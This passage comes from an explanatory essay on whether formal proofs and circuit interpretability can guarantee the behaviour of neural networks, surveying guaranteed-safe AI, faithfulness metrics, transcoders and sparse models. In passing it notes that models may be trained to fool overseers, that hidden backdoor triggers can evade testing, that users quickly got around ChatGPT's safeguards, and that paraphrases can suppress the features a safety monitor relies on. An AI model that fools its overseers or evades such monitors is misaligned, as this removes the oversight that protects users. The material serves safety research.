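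The alternative is to describe typical prompts with samples, which the ARC researcher would accept as long as the reasoning about the model stays deductive. In the simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known width and an unknown centre. One estimates the centre from the samples and then calculates the model's average output for that curve. The argument for using samples for the inputs but deduction for the model is that training has shaped the model to look good to us, and perhaps to fool us, while nothing has shaped the inputs that way. This seems reasonable for ordinary users but not for attackers, who choose prompts because they make the model fail. ARC has spent little time on the problem so far.

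A distribution can also change after somebody has measured it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), a position paper that argues for mathematical safety guarantees, gives the example of self-driving cars. A million safe miles are evidence of a low failure rate, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars, and the measured rate would then no longer apply. Deliberate misuse can change the distribution faster. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

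### Properties without a definition

The claim "this assistant never deceives its user" is hard to write as a specification. A rule against false statements would require a way to decide whether anything the assistant might assert is true, and it would still permit true statements that mislead. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), mentions genuine photographs shown out of context. A rule against asserting what the model believes to be false would require a reliable way to read beliefs from its activations. A rule against causing false beliefs would require a model of the user's mind.

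Dalrymple and colleagues find similar problems with the term "harmful". Whether advice does harm may depend on facts outside the network, about the person who receives it and the world they live in. People also disagree about borderline cases, so even a perfect model of the consequences would not settle what counts as harm.

We could replace a vague word like "harmful" with something measurable, such as the score a second network gives each answer, so that we could state a precise theorem about it. But a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary cases can stop doing so once a system is optimised against it (Goodhart's law). We could instead learn the specification from human choices, but many different sets of preferences can fit the same choices, even with unlimited data. A third approach is to require more than necessary, such as that the system has no incentive to influence the outside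 world. This condition may be easier to define, but it could exclude most of what people want the system for.

The ARC researcher similarly concludes that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality in general well. ARC's provisional alternative is to defer to what users would judge on reflection, but a system might influence users to approve of an outcome without improving it.

A part of a system can be harder to specify than the whole. Dalrymple and colleagues note that one can define safety for a self-driving car, for instance in terms of collisions, even though nobody can define what it means for the car's vision network to classify every object correctly. This complicates the 2020 argument, which relies on statements about circuits being easier to settle. Circuits may be easier to reason about, but "this unit detects curves" is harder to formalise than "this car does not hit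 anything".

### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees despite these difficulties. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

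They rank the options for each component by how much safety each option would provide. For world models, the options range from having none, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models verified against the laws of physics. Specifications range from the judgement of human testers to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Verifiers range from informal testing to proofs short enough for a person to read.

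Under the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues would rank near the top as verification, because their bounds are certain to hold. They need no world model, since they concern only the relation between the network's inputs and outputs, and their specification is about as simple as one can be. Most of the gap between these proofs and a proof that a model "never deceives" lies in the world model and the specification.

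The case for guarantees rests largely on the limits of testing. Testers can miss failures, and an attacker can plant a trigger in a model and make it cryptographically hard to find. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of civil engineering brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports theory over trial and error, but it supports proofs less strongly because, as Dickson points out, structural engineers' models give estimates of how a bridge will behave, not guarantees.

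An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself need to predict the world well, so a good enough model must be possible. And a guarantee can take the model's unreliability into account. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with probability at least

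(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is honest, but it can be expensive. With ε at 0.1% and 1,000 steps, the guarantee falls to about 37%.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, a verifier can check an AI system's output without anyone having to understand the system. One of their examples is a language model that translates a program between programming languages. The specification is that both programs do the same thing and that the new one is free of certain security flaws. The proof concerns only the two programs, so the model can remain a black box. For tasks like this, verification doesn't depend on the network's size or involve circuits. Checking outputs doesn't help with a conversation, where the output has no specification.

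Dickson's main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that certain internal errors would not make the software fail, but not that the rover would land safely. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

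Modelling living things is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus will harm people would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single, deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. We also lack the data needed to start such a simulation. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took Google years to make and filled 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise compares the advances in microbiology needed for such guarantees to a thousand years of progress.

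A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and checking an order against a list doesn't require simulating a body. The reply is fair, and this guarantee would be useful, but it is much narrower than the one Dickson attacked, since the synthesiser could still make a virus that isn't on the list.

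The two sides agree more about the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI systems to do much of the proof writing, and AI systems now write long computer-checked proofs. Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with this part, but thought that modelling and specification were harder, and a faster prover doesn't help with those. Dalrymple and colleagues think AI can help there too, for instance by finding cases where two proposed specifications differ. People would still have to decide which specification they meant.

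Even a sound proof of the right property has to apply to the system actually in use. Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that it matches the design in the proof, without hidden changes or manufacturing defects. For an online assistant, the theorem would apply to a particular set of weights, and users can't see which weights the company's servers are running. Dickson expects checking this to require continuous inspection of hardware and code, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

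## Do circuits found in language models describe the models themselves?

GPT-2's weights are public, so it is clear which network a claim about GPT-2 refers to. But researchers mostly test circuits in GPT-2 by altering the model or by studying a second network that imitates it. Their evidence therefore comes from a slightly different network and may not apply to GPT-2 itself.

### Finding and scoring a circuit

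The most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues identified the circuit in the smallest GPT-2 and named the task indirect object identification.

Finding such a circuit takes two prompts. The second has the same structure as the first but different names: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Researchers run the model on the first prompt, replace one part's activations with those from the second, and see how much this reduces the lead of "Mary" over "John" in the model's scores. The parts that matter most go into the circuit. To test the finished circuit, they keep its activations and replace everything else. The usual measure is

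faithfulness = lead with only the circuit intact / lead in the full model

If "Mary" leads by 4 in the full model and by 3.5 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 87.5%. (Some researchers first subtract the lead on the altered prompt from both numbers, so that the circuit gets credit only for responding to the names.)

The score can go above 100% because some parts of a model reduce the right answer's lead. Suppose four attention heads change the lead by +3, +2, −2 and +1, for a total of 4. A circuit made up of the first two gives a lead of 5, or 125%. A circuit made up of the first and the last scores exactly 100%, although it leaves out two strong heads whose effects cancel. GPT-2 does have heads that lower the right name's score in this task, so a circuit score of 100% is weaker evidence than it seems.

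### The choice of ablation

Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87% for their circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, remeasured its faithfulness with small changes to the procedure. When measuring faithfulness, researchers choose whether to replace a head's whole output or only single connections between heads, where to take the replacement values from, and whether to make the replacement at every word or only where the circuit is supposed to be inactive. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier papers, and no two had made all the same choices.

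Replacing single connections gave much higher scores than replacing whole outputs. When the researchers also took each word's position into account, the median score was well over 100%, even though this version best matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the circuit. Replacing activations at every position consistently gave lower scores.

A circuit's score even depends on whether we average the leads before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's leads are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100%. If we instead calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The second method also gives substantially higher scores for Wang and colleagues' circuit.

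Miller and colleagues argue that different ablations test different claims. They illustrate this with a transformer whose weights were compiled from a short program rather than trained, so its true circuit is known. The program calculates the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection in the model carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activations with those from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection seems not to belong to the circuit. If the activations are replaced with zeros instead, that information is lost and the connection seems essential.

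According to an earlier comparison, three automatic methods failed to recover this circuit fully. The methods replaced activations with those from other inputs, but the circuit treated as the correct answer was based on replacing them with zeros. Once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both and adapted the methods to work on single connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

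The same ambiguity affects the circuit in GPT-2. To predict "Mary", the model has to work out that a name comes next and then choose the right one. Replacing the activations outside the circuit with zeros removes the information needed for both steps, so the circuit has to include the parts that work out that a name comes next. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose between names. Researchers who describe "the circuit for indirect objects" without saying which ablation they used have not fully specified its task.

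### Stricter tests of known circuits

A faithfulness score doesn't come with a pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, therefore turned three ideals into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit should do better than the full model on about half the prompts and worse on the other half.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the original model's performance.
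- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

They applied these tests to six circuits. Two came from compiled transformers and passed all three tests. Another two came from small trained transformers. One of these, the induction circuit, continues repeated patterns (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" it predicts "ley"). It passed independence and minimality. The other predicts variable names in the documentation of Python functions and passed only minimality.

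The remaining two circuits came from GPT-2 and passed none of the tests. One was the circuit for indirect objects, and the other completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the first and about 50% from the second without making them noticeably less faithful.

A circuit that fails these demanding standards can still capture something specific to its task. Both GPT-2 circuits do, since they were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the full model. Passing the equivalence and independence tests is limited evidence that those properties hold, because a circuit passes if the data don't show a violation, and Shi and colleagues did not study how often their tests miss one.

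The usual check that a circuit is necessary also has a problem. For both GPT-2 circuits, replacing the circuit's activations with those from an altered prompt reduced performance more than replacing the whole model's activations. Replacing activations with zeros instead removed the effect. A large drop in performance after an ablation is therefore not enough to show that a circuit contains all the important parts, or only important ones.

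### Many explanations of one network

Hadad and colleagues designed their XOR network, which has several minimal circuits, to show that a faithful circuit need not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in trained networks. Their first example, which also computes XOR, has only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that each give the right answer on their own.

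Each of these 85 circuits also has many interpretations, 535.8 on average. An interpretation assigns a logical operation to every neuron so that the operations fit together and match the activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.25 as "true", and AND if we count only values above 0.75. Either reading can be part of a valid interpretation, provided that the later neurons have readings that fit it.

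Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't solve the problem. XOR can be written as "at least one but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by swapping intermediate values between runs and checking whether the network's output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both matched perfectly, and they could be placed in the network in a total of 159 ways.

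As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to four operations. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These networks are tiny, and a circuit counted as perfect if it produced the right outputs on the task's inputs. A stricter criterion could also require explaining what the excluded neurons do, which would rule out many of the candidates. Méloux and colleagues recommend moving toward such a criterion. They doubt that preferring simpler explanations would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation because it needs one more neuron.

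Different circuits can pass the same tests, and how much this matters depends on the claim. To prove something about a network's outputs, we can use any circuit for which we can bound the difference from the full network. But if the claim is that the model reaches its answer by a particular route, and two circuits that pass the same tests describe incompatible routes, we can't tell from those tests which one the model takes.

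### Variation between samples and phrasings

Automatic methods for finding circuits estimate the importance of every connection and keep the highest-scoring ones. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) examines why these methods give unstable results and distinguishes three problems. The circuit changes when new prompts are drawn from the same source, it also changes when the prompts are rephrased, and a circuit that is faithful on average can score very poorly on single prompts.

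A more accurate calculation reduces the first problem. Suppose the input moves from the altered prompt to the original in two steps, and one activation goes from 0 to 1 and then to 10. The model's output rises by 5 for each unit of activation in the first step and by 1 in the second. The standard method multiplies the average rate, 3, by the total change, 10, and gets 30. Wu and colleagues multiply each step's rate by that step's change and get 5 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 14, the activation's actual contribution. They tested both methods on two sizes each of GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of language models. The circuits found from different samples overlapped at least as much with their method as with the standard one, and often more.

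A deeper problem is that a circuit found with one phrasing of a task may not apply to another. Wu and colleagues studied how the smallest GPT-2 model makes verbs agree with their subjects, using sentences built from several templates. The circuits they found fell into two groups, which overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. The model therefore seems to have at least two circuits for subject–verb agreement, and since people can phrase the same task in countless ways, nobody can be sure of having found them all. In one case, the researchers used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, and it became more likely to choose a singular verb.

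The third problem turned out to be mostly harmless. The faithfulness ratio divides by the full model's response, so it can become enormous when that response is close to zero. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 between the two prompts and the circuit's by 0.21, the score is 2,100%. If the changes are 0.50 and 0.25, the score is 50%, which looks more reasonable even though the circuit is further from the model in absolute terms (0.25 rather than 0.20). Small denominators probably also explain many of the extreme scores that Miller and colleagues saw, some of them tens of thousands of percent, but they don't explain why scores depend on the ablation.

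The first step of the 2020 argument, that claims about circuits are falsifiable, holds for claims that specify the prompts, the ablation, the measure and the result that would count against them. Shi and colleagues, for instance, refuted the claim that the circuit for years contains no superfluous connections. Without those details, a claim such as "this circuit identifies the indirect object" is hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that a low score came from using the wrong ablation. Adding the details makes the claim much narrower, since it then describes only what GPT-2 does on certain sentences when somebody replaces certain activations in a certain way. Even then, 84 other circuits may also pass a test that could have refuted the proposed one.

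### Replacement networks

All the circuits so far consist of the model's own parts, which superposition makes hard to read. Replacement networks are meant to provide more readable ones. The simplest kind is the sparse autoencoder, which Gorton used to find additional curve detectors. In a language model, it computes features f from the residual stream h and then tries to rebuild h from them:

f = φ(W₁h + b₁)

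h ≈ W₂f + b₂

The function φ sets most features to zero. In GPT-2, h has 768 numbers, and a typical autoencoder for it has 24,576 features, of which perhaps 70 are active at a time. To label a feature, researchers usually have another language model read passages in which the feature is active and summarise what those passages have in common.

An autoencoder describes what is in the stream at one point but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same form, but researchers train it to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It can therefore replace the layer, and its weights connect readable features to one another.

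In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this idea to build a method for tracing circuits. Each feature in their cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP at that layer and every later one. For a single prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the model's answer.

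The transcoder is only approximate, so the graph also needs error terms:

MLP output = transcoder output + error

If one number in the true output is 10 and the transcoder gives 7, the error is 3. The researchers add this 3 back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns at the values the model computed for the prompt. These corrections, which must be recomputed for each new prompt, guarantee that the graph reproduces the model's output exactly, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. The graph doesn't explain the error terms, so if much of the answer depends on them, the graph explains only part of the answer.

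Anthropic's researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried on their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. Later work at Anthropic made progress on this, but according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, it does not usually lead to simple attention circuits, because of superposition across heads.

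A graph for one prompt would be more useful if its connections also held for other prompts. We can calculate a general weight between any two features by multiplying out the matrices between them, but many of these weights are misleading. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication for this line of research, this would happen even with perfect features. Thousands of features share a much smaller residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. These interference weights look like part of the mechanism but do nothing useful and may do harm.

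A cross-layer transcoder can also leave out intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Suppose a model first works out whether A and B are both true, then combines the result with C. A transcoder feature that can write to later layers could detect all three conditions at the start and deliver the final answer directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of failure in a small logical model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gives the same outputs, so anyone who judged the explanation by its outputs would get the wrong idea of how the model reasons.

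Some purposes may not require a replacement model. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's own MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as an autoencoder's, and they trace circuits directly through the neurons. This removes the gap between model and replacement, but the difficulties with ablation and uniqueness remain.

### What happens when the sentence changes

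Researchers usually evaluate a replacement network on ordinary text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff tested how well the interpretation it gives holds up under small changes in wording. They took sentences from Wikipedia and, in each one, chose a word with several meanings. For a minor paraphrase, they replaced one earlier word with a synonym. For a medium one, they replaced all the earlier content words, and for a major one, they had a language model rewrite the sentence.

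For each sentence, they recorded the model's activations under the paraphrases and noted the lowest and highest value of every number in the stream. These ranges define a box, which they searched for a point where the 20 strongest features differed as much as possible from those for the original sentence. The table shows the average overlap across layers, measured as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. An overlap of 0.54 means that about 14 of the 20 features stay the same, and 0.13 means that four or five do.

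| Model | Replacement | Overlap, minor paraphrase | Overlap, major paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |
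| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.20 |

One of their examples is the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment available online", which a safety reviewer might want to catch. For the word "culture", four of the eight strongest features in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 were about biology. The researchers allowed a single substitution, such as "somebody" for "someone", and searched the resulting box for a point that would suppress those four features. At the point they found, generic features such as research methods had replaced all four in the top eight.

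The new features belong to a point in the box, not to an actual sentence. A point can combine a number from one paraphrase with a number from another, and possibly no sentence produces that combination. The overlaps in the table therefore show how far features can shift within the range that paraphrases span, but not how often an ordinary rewording shifts them that much. The search can also miss the worst point, so the true minimum overlap may be lower than the table shows.

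Changes in features may not come from errors in the replacement, so Ladner and Althoff also measured the gap between the replacement and the model. The gap is the largest error in any single value of the rebuilt stream for an autoencoder, or of the MLP layer's output for a transcoder. Within each box, a verifier proved an upper bound on the gap, and a search for large errors gave a lower bound.

In layer 1 of GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff proved that the autoencoder's error stays below 1 for a typical sentence. That bound is not negligible, because paraphrasing a sentence changes the model's own stream by about as much. The bound grows in later layers, so much that they doubt the features can still be interpreted meaningfully. Loose proofs can't fully explain this growth, because the errors that the search actually found grow too. As one would expect, the bound is generally larger for the transcoder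 than for the autoencoder, since the transcoder has to imitate a calculation rather than copy its input.

They then retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the error over the whole box, which lowered the proved bound by about 90%. The new autoencoder used an average of 13.9 features instead of 74.4, though it rebuilt unaltered sentences slightly less well. But when they retrained and tested autoencoders on much smaller boxes, in which every number could change by only 0.01, the median bound rose from about 11 to 30.

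The tighter bound did little to stabilise the interpretation. Only two or three of the original 20 strongest features provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this largely to GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-word prediction on 21% of minor paraphrases. If the model processes two sentences differently, a faithful replacement should show different features. That is a fair point, but the 21% figure doesn't establish how much of the instability comes from the model. The prediction stayed the same on the other 79%, and a model's internal activations can change considerably without changing the word it predicts. Whatever its source, the instability is a problem for anyone who relies on features to detect dangerous requests.

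### Models trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and the model is less able to spread a concept over many connections.

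The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predict code equally well.

The quotation circuit is small enough to describe in full. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine connections, but its main components have 41 in total, so most of their connections to the rest of the model play no part in this task.

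Another circuit provides better evidence for such explanations, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict the model's mistakes. The model must decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. According to their analysis, it averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, two opening brackets in ten tokens would give an average of 0.2, and the model would correctly treat the list as nested. If the list grew to 40 tokens, the average would fall to 0.05, and the model should wrongly treat it as flat. Adding an unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list should cause the opposite mistake.

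Both predictions were correct for the full model, not only for the circuit. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The researchers derived a surprising claim from a circuit, and it could easily have been false, so this is the kind of test that the first step of the 2020 argument calls for.

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main findings but presents evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's "true computations". Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that sparse models still use different circuits for different phrasings of the same task. These circuits overlapped more as the models became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, which suggests that the models may be reusing the same few neurons for more purposes.

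*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines when each weight matters across the model's training text, to avoid depending on particular tasks. The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed up to 100 rules for recognising those places, each written as a short Python function. To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not.

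Suppose removing a weight raises the model's prediction error by 0.010. If restoring it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply recovers just 10%, the weight matters little in the places the rule excludes. A rule passed only if the first figure was at least 75% and the second at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that always applies would recover the whole effect without explaining anything.

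On new text, short rules reliably predicted when a weight matters for 15% of the sampled nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories. The figure was 1.5% in a dense model with the same design as the story model and 0.4% in a small Pythia model. Sparsity helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description. Even a successful rule predicts only when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight does.

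The biggest obstacle is that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They don't expect sparse models ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, which rules out training a leading model this way.

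They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. At every layer they trained a pair of small networks, called bridges, to translate activations between the two models. They also trained the sparse model so that a calculation could start in either model and finish in the other. They then edited one number at each position in the sparse model and translated the edit into a four-layer dense model, changing its representation of a quotation mark from double to single. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make it end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect.

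Both edits changed numbers that the researchers chose by hand, so they are only preliminary evidence that the models work alike. Gao and colleagues suggest that a bridged model could eventually cover a narrow but important area, such as deception, without imitating everything a leading model does. The sparse model would be another replacement network, and its circuits would support claims about the original only as far as someone could bound the difference between the two.

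## Do true statements about parts add up to a true statement about the whole?

A bound on the difference between a circuit and its model covers one part of the model at a time. A large model has thousands of parts, and a claim about its behaviour requires combining statements about all of them. Those statements can each be true without together implying anything about the whole model.

### What a valid combination needs

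Suppose the first part of a network doubles its input, so that inputs between 0 and 1 give outputs between 0 and 2. Suppose also that someone has proved that the second part's output stays below 5 for every input between 0 and 1.5. If the network receives 0.9, the first part passes on 1.8, which is outside the range the proof covers, so the two statements together put no bound on the final output.

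Statements about the parts and about the whole both have the form "for every input in set A, the output is in set B". Statements about successive parts can be chained if the first A contains every input that the claim about the whole covers, and each later A contains all of the previous B. For those inputs, the network's output is then in the last B. Each part's guarantee therefore has to cover everything the earlier parts can send it, including outputs they rarely produce. In a transformer, every part reads the residual stream, so a guarantee has to cover every combination of earlier outputs that can occur.

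One can also divide the inputs instead of the network, as ARC did when it split the inputs of M(2,2) into six regions. This is valid as long as the cases cover every input. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) similarly divides tasks into subtasks, such as addition by number of digits, and measures how much a model's circuit changes between them. If the circuit changes, a claim about addition in general needs a separate statement for each version of the circuit. The measure gives little weight to rare subtasks, which makes sense for predicting average performance but would leave a gap in a proof.

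A second condition applies when the statements are approximate, as most statements about trained networks are. If "this part doubles its input" is true only to within 0.01, the next part receives a slightly different number from the one we calculated, and it may magnify the difference. The errors must still be small enough at the output for the final claim to hold.

### How small errors grow

Take a network with ten layers, and replace each layer with a simpler description that is wrong by at most 0.01. Suppose also that each layer can stretch a difference in its input by a factor of up to 2. As in the crosscoder recipe, each layer in the worst case magnifies the error it receives and adds its own, so the total goes from 0.01 to 0.03, 0.07 and 0.15. After ten layers it is

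0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1) = 10.23

Half of this comes from the first layer alone, whose error doubles nine times and reaches 5.12.

The total is much smaller if the errors don't grow, or if they are independent and average zero, so that they partly cancel. When both hold, the squares of the errors add on average, and the typical total is √(10 × 0.01²) = 0.01 × √10, or about 0.032.

| | Errors all push the same way | Errors are independent |
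|---|---|---|
| Every layer doubles earlier errors | 10.23 | about 5.9 |
| No layer stretches earlier errors | 0.10 | about 0.03 |

The figures on the left are upper limits on the error, and those on the right are its typical sizes, which it sometimes exceeds. The worst case is over 300 times the most favourable figure, mostly because of the stretching. Independence makes little difference if every layer doubles the errors it receives.

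Even if a layer can double an error, it usually won't. For example, a layer might double differences along one direction of a 768-dimensional stream and leave the others unchanged. Its stretch factor is 2, but an error pointing in a random direction grows by only about 0.2%. A proof that uses only this factor has to assume that the error lies exactly along the doubled direction, and that the same happens in every later layer.

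Calculating a better factor is difficult because transformer components add their outputs to the residual stream. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves the two standard rules: stretch factors multiply when one map follows another, and they add when the maps' outputs are added. The stream itself has a factor of 1, so the rules can never give less than 1. If an attention head and then an MLP layer each have a factor of 0.5, the rules give 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for each step and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for both. The true factor may be lower. A component that subtracts half of the stream halves every error, but the rules still give 1.5 for that step. Proving the lower figure requires knowing how the component's output relates to the stream, which depends on the particular model.

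*BlockCert* (2025) contains a theorem, checked by computer in the proof language Lean, that turns an error and a stretch factor for each block of a transformer into an error bound for the whole. If no block stretches errors, the bound is the sum of the separate errors. According to *BlockCert*, though, nobody can yet prove this about all the blocks of a real transformer over every input. It therefore treats the stretch factors as a modelling assumption and takes the errors from recorded runs, so the theorem combines statements that are partly empirical.

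### Four matrices in one attention head

Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem in their shortest proofs about transformers that find the largest number. These proofs avoid fully multiplying out the four matrices that produce the attention scores: one that represents the last number, the query matrix, the key matrix, and one that represents the number being scored.

The researchers therefore split each matrix into one or two strong patterns and a small leftover. They could calculate exactly, with little computation, what the patterns contribute to the scores. They then needed to know how much the product of the four leftovers could change the difference between two scores. In the model they examined most closely, the true maximum is 1.85. Raising a number by one raises its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the leftovers' largest effect is about a quarter of that.

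| Method | Bound on the difference | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out and look | 1.85 (exact) | 0.3 |
| Multiply some matrices, then bound the rest | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Bound each matrix by the most it can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Bound differences one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Bound each matrix by its overall size | 2,732 | 390 |

The third row can be reconstructed by multiplying a few factors. The leftovers can stretch a vector by factors of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, which multiply to about 30, and comparing two scores multiplies this by √2. None of these factors is large, but multiplying them assumes that the direction one matrix stretches most is also the direction the next one stretches most.

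The last bound is useless because the numbers run only from 0 to 63, so an allowance of 390 steps exceeds any difference between them. Gross and colleagues describe the guarantee from approximating the matrices separately as trivial, although their detailed figures are a little better than that. With the bound of 97, the proof still guarantees 29% accuracy for this model, compared with 64% when the program multiplies some of the matrices first. With an allowance of 14 steps, the proof can cover only sequences whose largest number is far ahead of the rest. The lead is 17 or more in about 30% of sequences, which fits the 29% guarantee fairly well.

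When the researchers filled the four leftover matrices with random numbers of similar size, the largest difference averaged 1.31. The real figure of 1.85 is significantly higher, so the leftovers aren't pure noise. Still, an estimate that treated them as noise would have been only about 30% too low, while the bounds from separate matrices are too high by factors of 23 to almost 1,500.

The errors apparently don't compound because nothing lines them up, which isn't a mechanism that one could describe and use in a proof. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there may be no short explanation, understandable to people, of why noise and approximation errors fail to grow from layer to layer. They proved no theorem about this, and their main evidence is one small head. If they are right, understanding every important mechanism in a network would not be enough for a short proof about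 it, because the proof would also have to deal with everything unimportant. Multiplying the matrices out solves the problem when there are only four, but this doesn't work for a deep network, which has nonlinear functions between its matrices.

### Verifying a language model one block at a time

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* sets out a plan for meeting the first condition, coverage, in a language model. Ladner and Althoff tested replacement networks within boxes that contain the activations they recorded from paraphrases, but they haven't proved that a box contains every other activation the earlier layers could produce.

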